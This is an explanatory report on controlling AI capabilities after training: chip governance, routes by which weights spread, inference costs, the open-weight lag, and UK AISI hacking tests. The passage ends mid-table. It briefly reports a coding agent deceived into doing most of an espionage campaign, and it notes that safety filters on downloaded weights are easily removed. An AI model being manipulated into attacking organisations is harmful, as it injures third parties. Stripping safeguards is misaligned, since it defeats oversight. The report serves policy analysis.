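# Controlling AI capabilities after a model has been trained

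## What changes once a model has been trained?

Controlling AI capabilities after training means limiting who can use the abilities of a finished AI model, and for what. Governments have mostly tried to act earlier. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips that very few companies can make, and since 2022 the United States has used export rules on those chips to slow rival programmes. Training produces a computer file, and anyone with a copy of that file and a machine to run it on can use the model without repeating the training. At that stage, a government or company that wants to limit a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computer networks, has to rely on the terms of access to the developer's servers, the security around the file, the law on publishing it, and the supply of hardware that runs it.

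### From training run to working model

A language model consists of a design and a very long list of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives enough detail to follow how one of them was trained. The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for any one token (a word or piece of a word). In the first stage, pre-training, the model goes through 33 trillion tokens, predicting each one from those before it. After every batch, software adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per active weight per token, so this stage takes 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 operations. People in the field use the word "compute" for both this work and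 the hardware that does it.

A model that has only been pre-trained continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. DeepSeek therefore trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each specialist first went through fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, in this case good ones from its field. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

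DeepSeek then merged the specialists into one model by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). At each step as the student writes text, it gives every possible next token x a probability S(x), and the teacher gives the same token a probability T(x). Training reduces the sum of S(x) × log(S(x)/T(x)) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match exactly. DeepSeek could read the teachers' full probabilities because it owned them. An outsider distilling a rival's model usually sees only the finished answers, but can still train on those.

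Inference means running the trained model to produce answers. V4-Pro is an open-weight model because DeepSeek put its weights on a public website, where anyone can download them and then run or change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model instead. Customers send requests over the internet to the provider's servers.

### Why policy settled on chips

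*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) set out what became the standard case for governing AI through hardware, based on four properties. Large training runs are detectable, because they need thousands of chips in data centres with heavy power and cooling equipment, most of which are visible in satellite images. Chips are excludable, because whoever holds one can stop others from using it, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another. They are quantifiable, because inspectors can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain is also concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for designing the data-centre processors. Controls on this hardware could also be narrow,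 since by the paper's estimate high-end AI chips for data centres were roughly one in every 400,000 chips produced in 2022.

They rated the trained model on the same four properties.

| Property | Chips | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detectability | High | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Low |
| Supply-chain concentration | High | High |

These are one group's judgments from early 2024. In the right-hand column, "medium" excludability covers two very different situations, since a developer can easily withhold a model on a private server but cannot withhold a published one. The "high" in the last row reflected a time when only a handful of companies worked at the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that Chinese developers had become major suppliers of open-weight models and that the best closed models were less than a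 year ahead.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that a single copy of a model runs on so little hardware that nobody can reliably find the computers it runs on. They concluded that rules on the use of models would fail against the worst risks unless governments also regulated training. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argued that policy was based on a "Big Compute" picture of large, visible, closed models, while small, hidden and open-weight ones were becoming more capable. For example, an American executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. By the rule of thumb, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used about a tenth of that.

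### Why a file is harder to control than uranium

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Until it published the weights eleven days after launch, Moonshot could have ended public use of K3 by switching off its service. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, a blog note from the day the weights came out, Willison (2026) put the download at 1.56 terabytes and counted seven providers already selling access through one marketplace. The file takes about three and a half hours to copy at one gigabit per second and fits on an ordinary two-terabyte drive. Software for running K3 and training it further was available the same day, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026).

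Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, and the new holder needs no further contact with the developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do with a model on its own servers: monitor usage, cap the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. The developer has none of these controls over a downloaded copy. Filters shipped with the weights do not help much, because a user who has the model can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out.

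Removing a published model from the original website does not delete copies that others have already downloaded. Even a developer that never published its model would struggle to prove it had destroyed every copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that once other states know a model exists, it may be infeasible to verify to them that every copy is gone, even if that is true.

Enriched uranium is the comparison that people in this debate reach for most, and it fits the training stage fairly well. Ore becomes yellowcake and then enriched fuel or weapons material. Each step takes large, expensive plant, and inspectors can follow the material by weight. Sastry and colleagues describe nuclear safeguards as a kind of accounting: records of who made the material, where it went, how its holder used it and how they disposed of it, with inspections and remote monitoring as checks. If ten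 kilograms leave a store, the store is ten kilograms short. In their analogy a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. (Chips are the harder of the two to catch at a border, because they give off no radiation.)

Trained weights can't be tracked like nuclear material, because a thief can copy them without leaving anything missing from the owner's inventory. Weights are also not much like a leaked bomb design. Sastry and colleagues note that design information alone has often not been enough to build a nuclear weapon, since the builder still needs the material, whereas someone with moderate skill can use published weights without paying for training. The closest equivalents to a serial number are a watermark hidden in the weights and a test that infers which original model a variant came from. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes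 both as useful for tracing misuse afterwards but says a determined user can defeat them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that controlling a trained model is more like controlling encryption than controlling centrifuges. In the 1970s, the American government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method, an idea that anyone can write down. The paper concludes that governance should move back to hardware, which can be physically inspected.

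### Five routes out

There are five ways a capability can spread beyond the developer that first built it. Each has its own control point, where someone can still refuse, limit, monitor or stop its use.

When a provider hosts a model, customers can use it without receiving the model file. The provider controls access through its accounts and servers, where staff can reject a customer, block a request or shut the model down. Woodward and Rogoyski describe both the limits and the strength of this control. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had deceived its coding agent into doing most of the work of an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required licences before any foreign person could use Anthropic's two most advanced models. The company could not quickly separate foreign users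 from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Outsiders can distill a model by training another model to imitate its outputs. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) defines the aim as recovering a large fraction of the useful performance at lower cost or under weaker governance. Here too, the provider can intervene, by detecting customers who collect answers in bulk and cutting off their access. Once a model's weights are public, the provider loses this control, because anyone can run the model and collect its answers on their own machines.

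Hackers or insiders can steal a closed model by copying its weights, and preventing this depends on the developer's own security. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) also suggests building models that run only on particular hardware, so that a leaked copy would be less useful.

The publication of a model's weights is controlled through the developer's decision to release them and any law that binds that decision. The developer can publish the weights, keep them private, or give them only to approved researchers. Private weights can still be published later, but publication cannot be reversed.

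In independent rediscovery, another laboratory reaches the same ability by training its own model, without taking anything from the first developer. The control point is the supply of training hardware, and secrecy about methods helps. This control weakens with time because better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models the process with three developers that have different budgets. The richest reaches an ability first, a second with a moderate budget follows once training has become cheaper, and the third waits longer. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year, so a hundredfold drop would take between a little over one year and a little over four. The same efficiency gains also push the richest developer further ahead, which is some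 reassurance to a government worried about losing a race, but much less to one worried about a fixed threshold, such as the ability to help design a pathogen.

### Three kinds of actor

How much each of these control points matters depends on the adversary. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, says risk assessments often don't specify the adversary, and proposes six attributes for describing one: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Three kinds of actor differ on nearly all of these attributes.

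A state-backed laboratory has engineers, data centres and years to work with. South Korea's national model project shows the resources that even a mid-sized effort involves, though nothing here suggests ill intent on its part. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), its developers planned a model of 688 billion weights around 512 Nvidia B200 chips running for about 70 days. A laboratory of this kind can retrain any model it obtains, so refusals built into a published model hardly slow it down. It also wants to train successors and serve many users at once, both of which require many chips.

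A criminal group wants income. It has some skill and money, plans over weeks or months, and will use any model that is cheap and good enough. It needs reliable inference without refusals, either on rented servers or through accounts in false names. This exposes it to account bans, checks by cloud companies and running costs.

A person working alone has perhaps one computer and a subscription, and no colleagues to fill gaps in their knowledge or notice when the model is wrong. Refusals and bans probably matter most for this person, until someone else posts a version of the model with the refusals removed.

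The boundaries are not firm. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had a state sponsor but chose to use a commercial service, as a criminal might.

### The hardware that running still takes

All three actors need a machine to run the model on. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors, while running one takes a single cluster of a few. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) describes serving DeepSeek's smaller model, which has 284 billion weights, from one server with four AMD accelerators. A small organisation may therefore be able to run a single copy. Serving a million users takes far more hardware, and Sastry and colleagues noted that inference already took up most AI compute in 2024 because so many people were using the models. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* adds that open weights, and the security of closed ones, will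 matter somewhat less if the best results come to depend on far more compute at the time of use. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems.

Once a model has been trained, copying its weights doesn't require scarce inputs, but running it may still require inputs such as chips. The question is how much power over the model this gives whoever controls the chips, and whether that power, combined with the control points on the five routes, can replace the leverage that chips gave over training.

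## How much computing power does it take to run a trained model?

Running a trained model on one task takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train it, but running it for millions of users can take as much hardware as training did, or more. So whoever controls the chips has little power over a person who needs one copy for one job, but much more over a company or state that wants to run many AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using software tools).

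### Counting the operations

Inference has a rule of thumb similar to the one for training in the previous section. In both rules, N is the number of weights, or parameters, that the model uses for each token.

- Training: 6 × N × number of training tokens
- Inference: 2 × N × number of tokens read or written

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the 2 in the rule for running a model. Training does the same calculation, then works backwards through the model to find out how each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes about four more operations per weight, which gives the 6 in the training rule. Both rules ignore attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. The training rule also covers only a single run, not the experiments and failed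 attempts before it.

For many large models, N is much smaller than the total number of weights because they use a design called mixture-of-experts. Most layers of such a model contain many separate blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* has 896 experts, according to its model card (a developer's published data sheet). The router picks 16 for each token, and two additional shared experts always run, so only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion weights, a little under 4%, are active for each token.

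For example, training a model with 3 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, on 30 trillion tokens takes 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9×10^24, operations. If an agent built on this model processes 100 million tokens during one very long task, that takes 2 × 50 billion × 100 million, or 10^19, operations, about 1/900,000 of the training total. A single chip sustaining 10^15 useful operations a second would need about 285 years for the training and less than three hours for the agent's task.

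Three hours is too optimistic, because a chip writing text spends much of its time waiting for memory. The model can read a prompt in large batches of tokens, but it must write its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chips must fetch all the active weights from memory again. NVIDIA (2026) measured both speeds for GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with 753 billion weights, on a small cluster. With one user, the cluster read 1,600 tokens a second and wrote 31.

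### Fitting the model into memory

Each token uses only a few experts, but the next token may need different ones, so all of them have to be in memory. The memory needed to hold the weights therefore depends on their total number and on the number of bits used to store each one. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight, then often round the weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, which is called quantisation. At 4 bits, the illustrative model's 3 trillion weights take up 1.5 terabytes. A server with eight accelerators (AI chips) of 192 gigabytes each has 1.536 terabytes, so the model just fits. That leaves almost no working memory, which stores the model's intermediate results for all the text it has processed so far.

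Two current open-weight models show how accurate these estimates are. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved K3, in October 2026. Its size comes from *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT Home. Amazon released its first open-weight language model, Ergo, on 1 December. Its specifications come from TrustList's *Ergo*, an entry in a software directory. The table lists the developers' own prices for hosted access.

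| | Illustrative model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Amazon Ergo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total weights | 3 trillion | 2.8 trillion | 1.1 trillion |
| Active per token | 50 billion | about 104 billion | 55 billion |
| Operations per token | 1.0×10^11 | 2.1×10^11 | 1.1×10^11 |
| Size at 16 bits | 6 TB | about 5.6 TB | 2.22 TB |
| Size at 4 bits | 1.5 TB | about 1.4 TB | 626 GB |
| Price per million tokens, input / output | – | $2 / $10 | $1 / $3 |

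A 4-bit model takes slightly more than half a byte per weight, because the format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and some parts of the model usually stay at higher precision. Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights take 626 gigabytes instead of 550, which fits on four 192-gigabyte chips. The original K3 download was 1.56 terabytes, slightly too big for eight of those chips. Dell's listing for K3 specifies a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips. Eight B300s have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, enough for the model and a good deal of working memory.

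Renting that hardware is affordable for a small company. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 an hour and a 192-gigabyte B200 at $9.52 in late November. At that rate, eight B300s cost about $87 an hour, or $63,000 a month. These prices are approximate. For the older H100 chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised price of $3.53 and an index of actual deals at $2.74 in the same week of October.

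Users can also run large models without data-centre hardware. NVIDIA ran GLM 5.3 on a cluster of eight DGX Sparks, desktop machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each. The model takes up about 470 gigabytes when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, and the cluster generated 31 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. A DGX Spark cost $3,999 when it went on sale in October 2025, so eight would cost about $32,000 at that price, not including cables and a network switch.

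Further compression lets larger models run on older servers. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit rounding from the fine-tuning stage onwards, so its standard version is 4-bit. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, made by a third party, QuantTrio, stores the experts at 2.5 bits per weight. This lets K3 run on one server with eight H200 chips, which have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Rounding a finished model this heavily usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the loss can be worse on long tasks, where small errors accumulate. The loss may not matter to someone who only needs a model that is good enough.

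### One copy, one task, a million agents

A company or criminal group can therefore easily afford to get one copy running, and a well-off individual can just about afford it. The cost of using the copy depends on how much work it does.

Running a trained model on an ordinary task costs very little. Amazon (2026) tested Ergo and K3.1 Pro on software engineering tasks drawn from its own businesses. Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task, and K3.1 Pro averaged $1.58 and 21.7 minutes. Token prices are a poor guide to the cost of a task. Ergo's output tokens cost less than a third as much as K3.1 Pro's, but its tasks were only about 10% cheaper.

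If all the tokens in the illustration's 100-million-token agent run were output, the run would cost $300 on Ergo and $1,000 on K3.1 Pro. A real run would probably cost less, because agents mostly reread their own earlier work and Amazon charges only $0.03 per million tokens for input that its servers have recently processed. A run with 90 million such tokens, 8 million new input tokens and 2 million output tokens would cost about $17 on Ergo. Each run in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, which the next section covers, falls within this range.

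Users who want to hide their activity from the provider pay much more. Suppose someone rents the eight B300s privately and runs a single agent that writes 50 tokens a second. They would get 180,000 tokens an hour for $87, or about $480 per million, compared with Moonshot's hosted price of $10. The hosted price is low because a provider serves many customers from the same copy of the model and can produce a token for several of them each time the chips fetch the weights. Even on NVIDIA's desktop cluster, going from one user to eight raised total output from 31 to 67 tokens a second, although each user got only 18. A private user can get some of the same savings by running several agents at once. Even a bill of tens of thousands of dollars for a long private run would not stop a criminal group that expected to make a million.

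Very large numbers of agents would need much more computing power. A cluster that trained the illustrative model in 90 days would sustain about 1.2×10^18 operations a second. If it wrote text as efficiently as it trained, it could produce 11.6 million tokens a second, enough for roughly 230,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. At that rate, a million agents would need more than four such clusters. The true number is probably higher, because writing is less efficient than training. At Ergo's output price, a million agents writing around the clock would cost $540,000 an hour, or $4.7 billion a year.

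Developers have to fit all of this onto the same chips that they use for research and for training the next model. Few of them publish how they divide their compute. Josh You's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, only a minority of it on the final training runs of released models, and about $2 billion on serving its models. The estimate covers one company two years ago, when it had far fewer users, so today's split could be quite different. But it suggests that the 6 × N × tokens formula misses most of the compute needed to stay at the frontier. A developer that is short of chips has to choose between serving customers and doing research. *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Huxiu (虎嗅), describes Moonshot in that position, planning both a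 still larger flagship model and a cheaper, faster one with a limited stock of chips.

### Ord's argument that weights will matter less

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in early 2025 that the balance between the two formulas was about to change. Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) started from reports that larger pre-training runs were bringing disappointing gains. At the same time, OpenAI had shown that its "reasoning model" o1, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers, did better the longer it worked on a problem. Ord offered a rule of thumb for comparing the two ways of spending compute, measured in factors of ten:

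effective scale-up = factors of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × factors of ten in inference

By this rule, using 10,000 times more computing power to run a model improves its performance about as much as using 630 times more to train it. A model trained with 10^24 operations would then perform about as well as one trained with 6 × 10^26.

Ord then considered a future in which training stays at about the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, while the compute spent on each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief who steals the weights saves the cost of a GPT-4-sized training run, and that saving shrinks every year as training gets cheaper. The thief, like anyone who downloads an open-weight model, still has to pay for inference, which at the scale of a commercial service would cost far more than the original training. Ord concluded that both securing closed weights and restricting open ones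 would become less important. When training finished, the developer could also run only one hundredth as many copies on the same chips.

The argument works for large-scale use but is weak for a single dangerous task. Ord accepted this in a revised version, which GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published in October 2025. The revision softened the conclusion and added that inference scaling could make some kinds of misuse easier. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon needs good answers to a few questions. If extra inference improves the answers, more of the models already in circulation can give that person the help they need.

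The earlier figures support this. A hundredfold increase would take the 100-million-token run from 10^19 to 10^21 operations, about one nine-thousandth of the training. On Ergo, with the same mix of tokens, its price would rise from $17 to about $1,700. That would deter some individuals, but a state or an organised criminal group could easily afford it. Technical limits may matter more than price. Ord noted that many methods of using more inference stop helping after a certain point, and that researchers have to find new methods to get past it.

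### Do falling prices undo it?

If Ord's argument rests on inference being expensive, it should weaken as inference gets cheaper. The best-known measurement, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Cottier et al., 2025), tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of several tests. The price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of 50-fold. At the median rate, a hundredfold increase in cost would be offset in about 14 months, and at the slowest rate in a little over two years. The steepest declines came from the most recent and shortest stretches of data, so I would give the slower rates more weight in a forecast.

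Prices are still falling with recent releases, though less steeply. Huxiu reports that Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came out 99 days after K3 at about two-thirds of the price, while the score on a general index of ability rose from roughly 44 to 55. At that rate, the price would fall 4.5-fold in a year, without counting the improvement in ability. Moonshot was not competing on price. K3.1 Pro cost 16 times as much for a million tokens each of input and output as the small models that its rivals DeepSeek and MiniMax had released about a week earlier, at those models' off-peak rates.

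These trends help a thief less than they seem to. Much of the fall in price comes from newer, smaller models matching the performance of older, larger ones. A thief would have to switch to another model to benefit from that, which would make stealing the weights largely unnecessary. Running a fixed set of weights gets cheaper only through better software, compression or cheaper hardware, and hardware has recently been getting more expensive. Silicon Data figures in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a brief from a Chinese technology outlet, show that short-term B200 rentals cost 28% more in November 2026 than in May, and two-year contracts cost 14% more.

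Models are also using more tokens per task. K3 always reasons before it answers, at a low, high or maximum setting, and the default is maximum. Some users of K3.1 Pro complained to Huxiu that a single 3D-modelling task had used up their allowance. Longer reasoning partly offsets the savings from cheaper tokens, so a service with many users can keep needing more chips even as the price of any fixed task falls.

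### When the inference happens during training

Ord treated inference during a developer's own training process as a separate case. A developer can let its current model think for a very long time, keep the best answers, and train the next model to produce answers of that quality directly. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It started with a network that guessed good moves without looking ahead. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, running the network thousands of times per move to search possible continuations, which made it play much better but much more slowly. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search would choose, so the new network played better without searching, and then repeated the cycle with the improved network. Ord thought language models might improve in the same way, possibly very fast. The GovAI version adds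 that governments would see less of this progress, because the strongest systems could stay inside the company.

This reverses the earlier argument about control over weights. The developer runs the extra inference once, during training, and the weights retain the benefit. Anyone who then copies the file gets the improvement without repeating that inference.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training compute, most notably for reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once. Reinforcement learning is largely inference, because the model has to produce a great many attempts to be scored. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 55.95% for K3. It has the same number of weights as K3, and about the same number are active per token, so running a copy takes about the same hardware. Moonshot published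 the weights in early November, so anyone could get the result of the extra training by downloading them.

So far, developers seem to be doing both. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, wrote in a joint article with Google DeepMind staff that compute for reasoning training had been growing tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training had been growing four- to fivefold a year. The GovAI paper cites reports that the American company xAI used about as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training for its model Grok 4, though Ord saw little improvement from it. Pre-training has grown too. Moonshot's K2, from July 2025, had one trillion weights, and K3 has nearly three times as many. Ord's scenario, in which training stays frozen and inference keeps growing, therefore looks less likely than it did in early 2025. The hoped-for result,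 that open or stolen weights would lose most of their value, also looks less likely.

### Who gains when compute goes further

Lennart Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown's 2023 paper on compute efficiency, the source of the model with three developers, distinguishes two effects of cheaper compute. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of ability. The performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level for the same money. The paper is mainly about training, but the distinction applies equally to inference.

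Suppose a task costs $1,000 this year and prices fall 50-fold by next year. The access effect is that many more people can pay for the task, which now costs $20. The performance effect is that someone who still has $1,000 can buy 50 times as much inference. By Ord's rule, this improves performance about as much as a 15-fold increase in training compute, as long as the model can use the extra inference. The performance effect benefits the richest users most in absolute terms, because they can also afford the strongest models.

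A government that controls most of the chips can keep running better models, on more problems, than its rivals. It might use that lead to find and repair weaknesses in its own computer networks before others can exploit them. But controlling chips has much less influence over who can use a model at all. Where a single successful use is enough to do the harm, the lead gives the government time to prepare and little more.

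### Why training compute is a poor measure of a reasoning model

Under several laws, the compute used to train a model determines whether it needs scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act imposes additional duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The illustrative model, at 9×10^24, falls just below that threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would also fall just below it, at 9.7×10^24, if only pre-training were counted, but later training stages may well have pushed its total above the threshold.

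According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted the Act, and more of it reliably produced a more capable model. Reasoning training has since made models much more capable with little additional compute. In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI probably built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o had already taken. GPT-4o scored 48% on a set of very hard science questions and 50% on difficult competition mathematics, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. Spending the same compute on further pre-training would have changed very little. DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's published results after about 3.5×10^24 operations of training, roughly a third of the European threshold, according to Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap*.

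Much of the work behind a strong model may also go uncounted. When a small model learns from a large "teacher" model by distillation, regulators typically count only the small model's training run. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. The usual totals also omit the separate models that developers train to score answers during reinforcement learning. After release, tools such as web search and code execution raise a model's performance without further training.

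Ord pointed out that it is difficult to add inference to the threshold, because a training threshold applies to the finished model, whereas the amount of inference depends on what each user does with it. He suggested a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 operations, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, but admitted that this would make the rule more complicated and its boundary less clear. Epoch AI would keep training compute as a first filter, because developers can estimate it before a run begins and auditors can check it afterwards, and because the most advanced abilities will probably still appear first in the most expensive models. Regulators would then use tests of the models to decide which ones are dangerous.

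Those tests also have to account for computing power used at inference, because a model that fails a dangerous task after a minute of reasoning may succeed after a day. Caparelli Piochi therefore proposes that providers declare the largest reasoning budget they offer, test for dangerous abilities at that budget, and keep records of the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. A company that hosts its model can do all of this because it sets the maximum budget. For open-weight models, Caparelli Piochi proposes only a disclosure in the model card, since users who run the weights themselves can let the model reason for as long as they can pay for the hardware.

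## How soon do the best models' abilities appear in models anyone can download?

On general tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 have matched closed models that were two to six months old. On tests of hacking ability, the delay has mostly been four to seven months. A developer that keeps a dangerous ability on its own servers should therefore expect a downloadable model to have a similar ability within a year, even if nobody steals the developer's weights. These figures depend a good deal on how researchers measure the delay.

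### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time from when a closed model first reaches a given score on some index of ability to when a developer publishes the weights of a model with that score.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the programmer yaroslavvb (2026) applied this to GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. This lag measures how much earlier a closed model reached the same score, not how far open models are from the top score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60 at the time.

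*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another Artificial Analysis index, built to compare models over several years, and included closed models only if the public could use them.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Lag at release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 95 days |
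| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. Closed models improve in jumps, so these two open models, 14 points apart, matched closed models released almost three months apart.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Figures taken on release day therefore show the lag at its smallest. If the lag at release is L days and the next advance comes G days later, the average lag over that period is L + G/2. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. Without any other open release in between, the lag would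 have grown from 95 days to 195, averaging 145.

### Epoch AI's index and Mozilla's report

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, so that models that took different tests can be compared. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

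I would not read much into that widening, because the individual scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) from five months earlier. But Epoch AI gives an interval of 148.4 to 159.3 for K2.6. The low end would put it below GPT-5, from August 2025, and the high end would put it level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days after K2.6. Some of the error probably affects all the models in the same direction, so the lag is less uncertain than this range suggests, but a one-month change could easily be noise.

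Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from a different kind of measurement. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Mozilla's fit to METR's data puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models has been doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed model should manage tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open one. In the same fit, the task length for open models doubles every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, though Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified and I doubt that either rate is known well enough for that forecast.

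The gap varies by type of work. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on a test of working in a computer's command line, against 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% on a test of finding several facts hidden in a million tokens of text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 41%. Most of the task comparisons use figures from the companies that sell the models.

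### The UK institute's hacking tests

General indexes give little information about the abilities governments most want to control. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measured the lag in hacking ability in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and two kinds of test.

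The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software, working out how a compiled program functions, attacking websites, or cryptography. AISI sorted them by the experience a person would need:

- 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience
- 25 for people with roughly one to three years in security
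- 19 for people with three to ten years
- 8 for experts with ten years or more

Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to the network and has to complete a chain of 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run, the same size as the agent run priced in the previous section. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse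 than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind the best models, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2. But V4-Pro's lag on the network attack must have been longer than seven months, since it did worse than a second-tier model that was seven months old.

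The open models were also cheaper to run:

| | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
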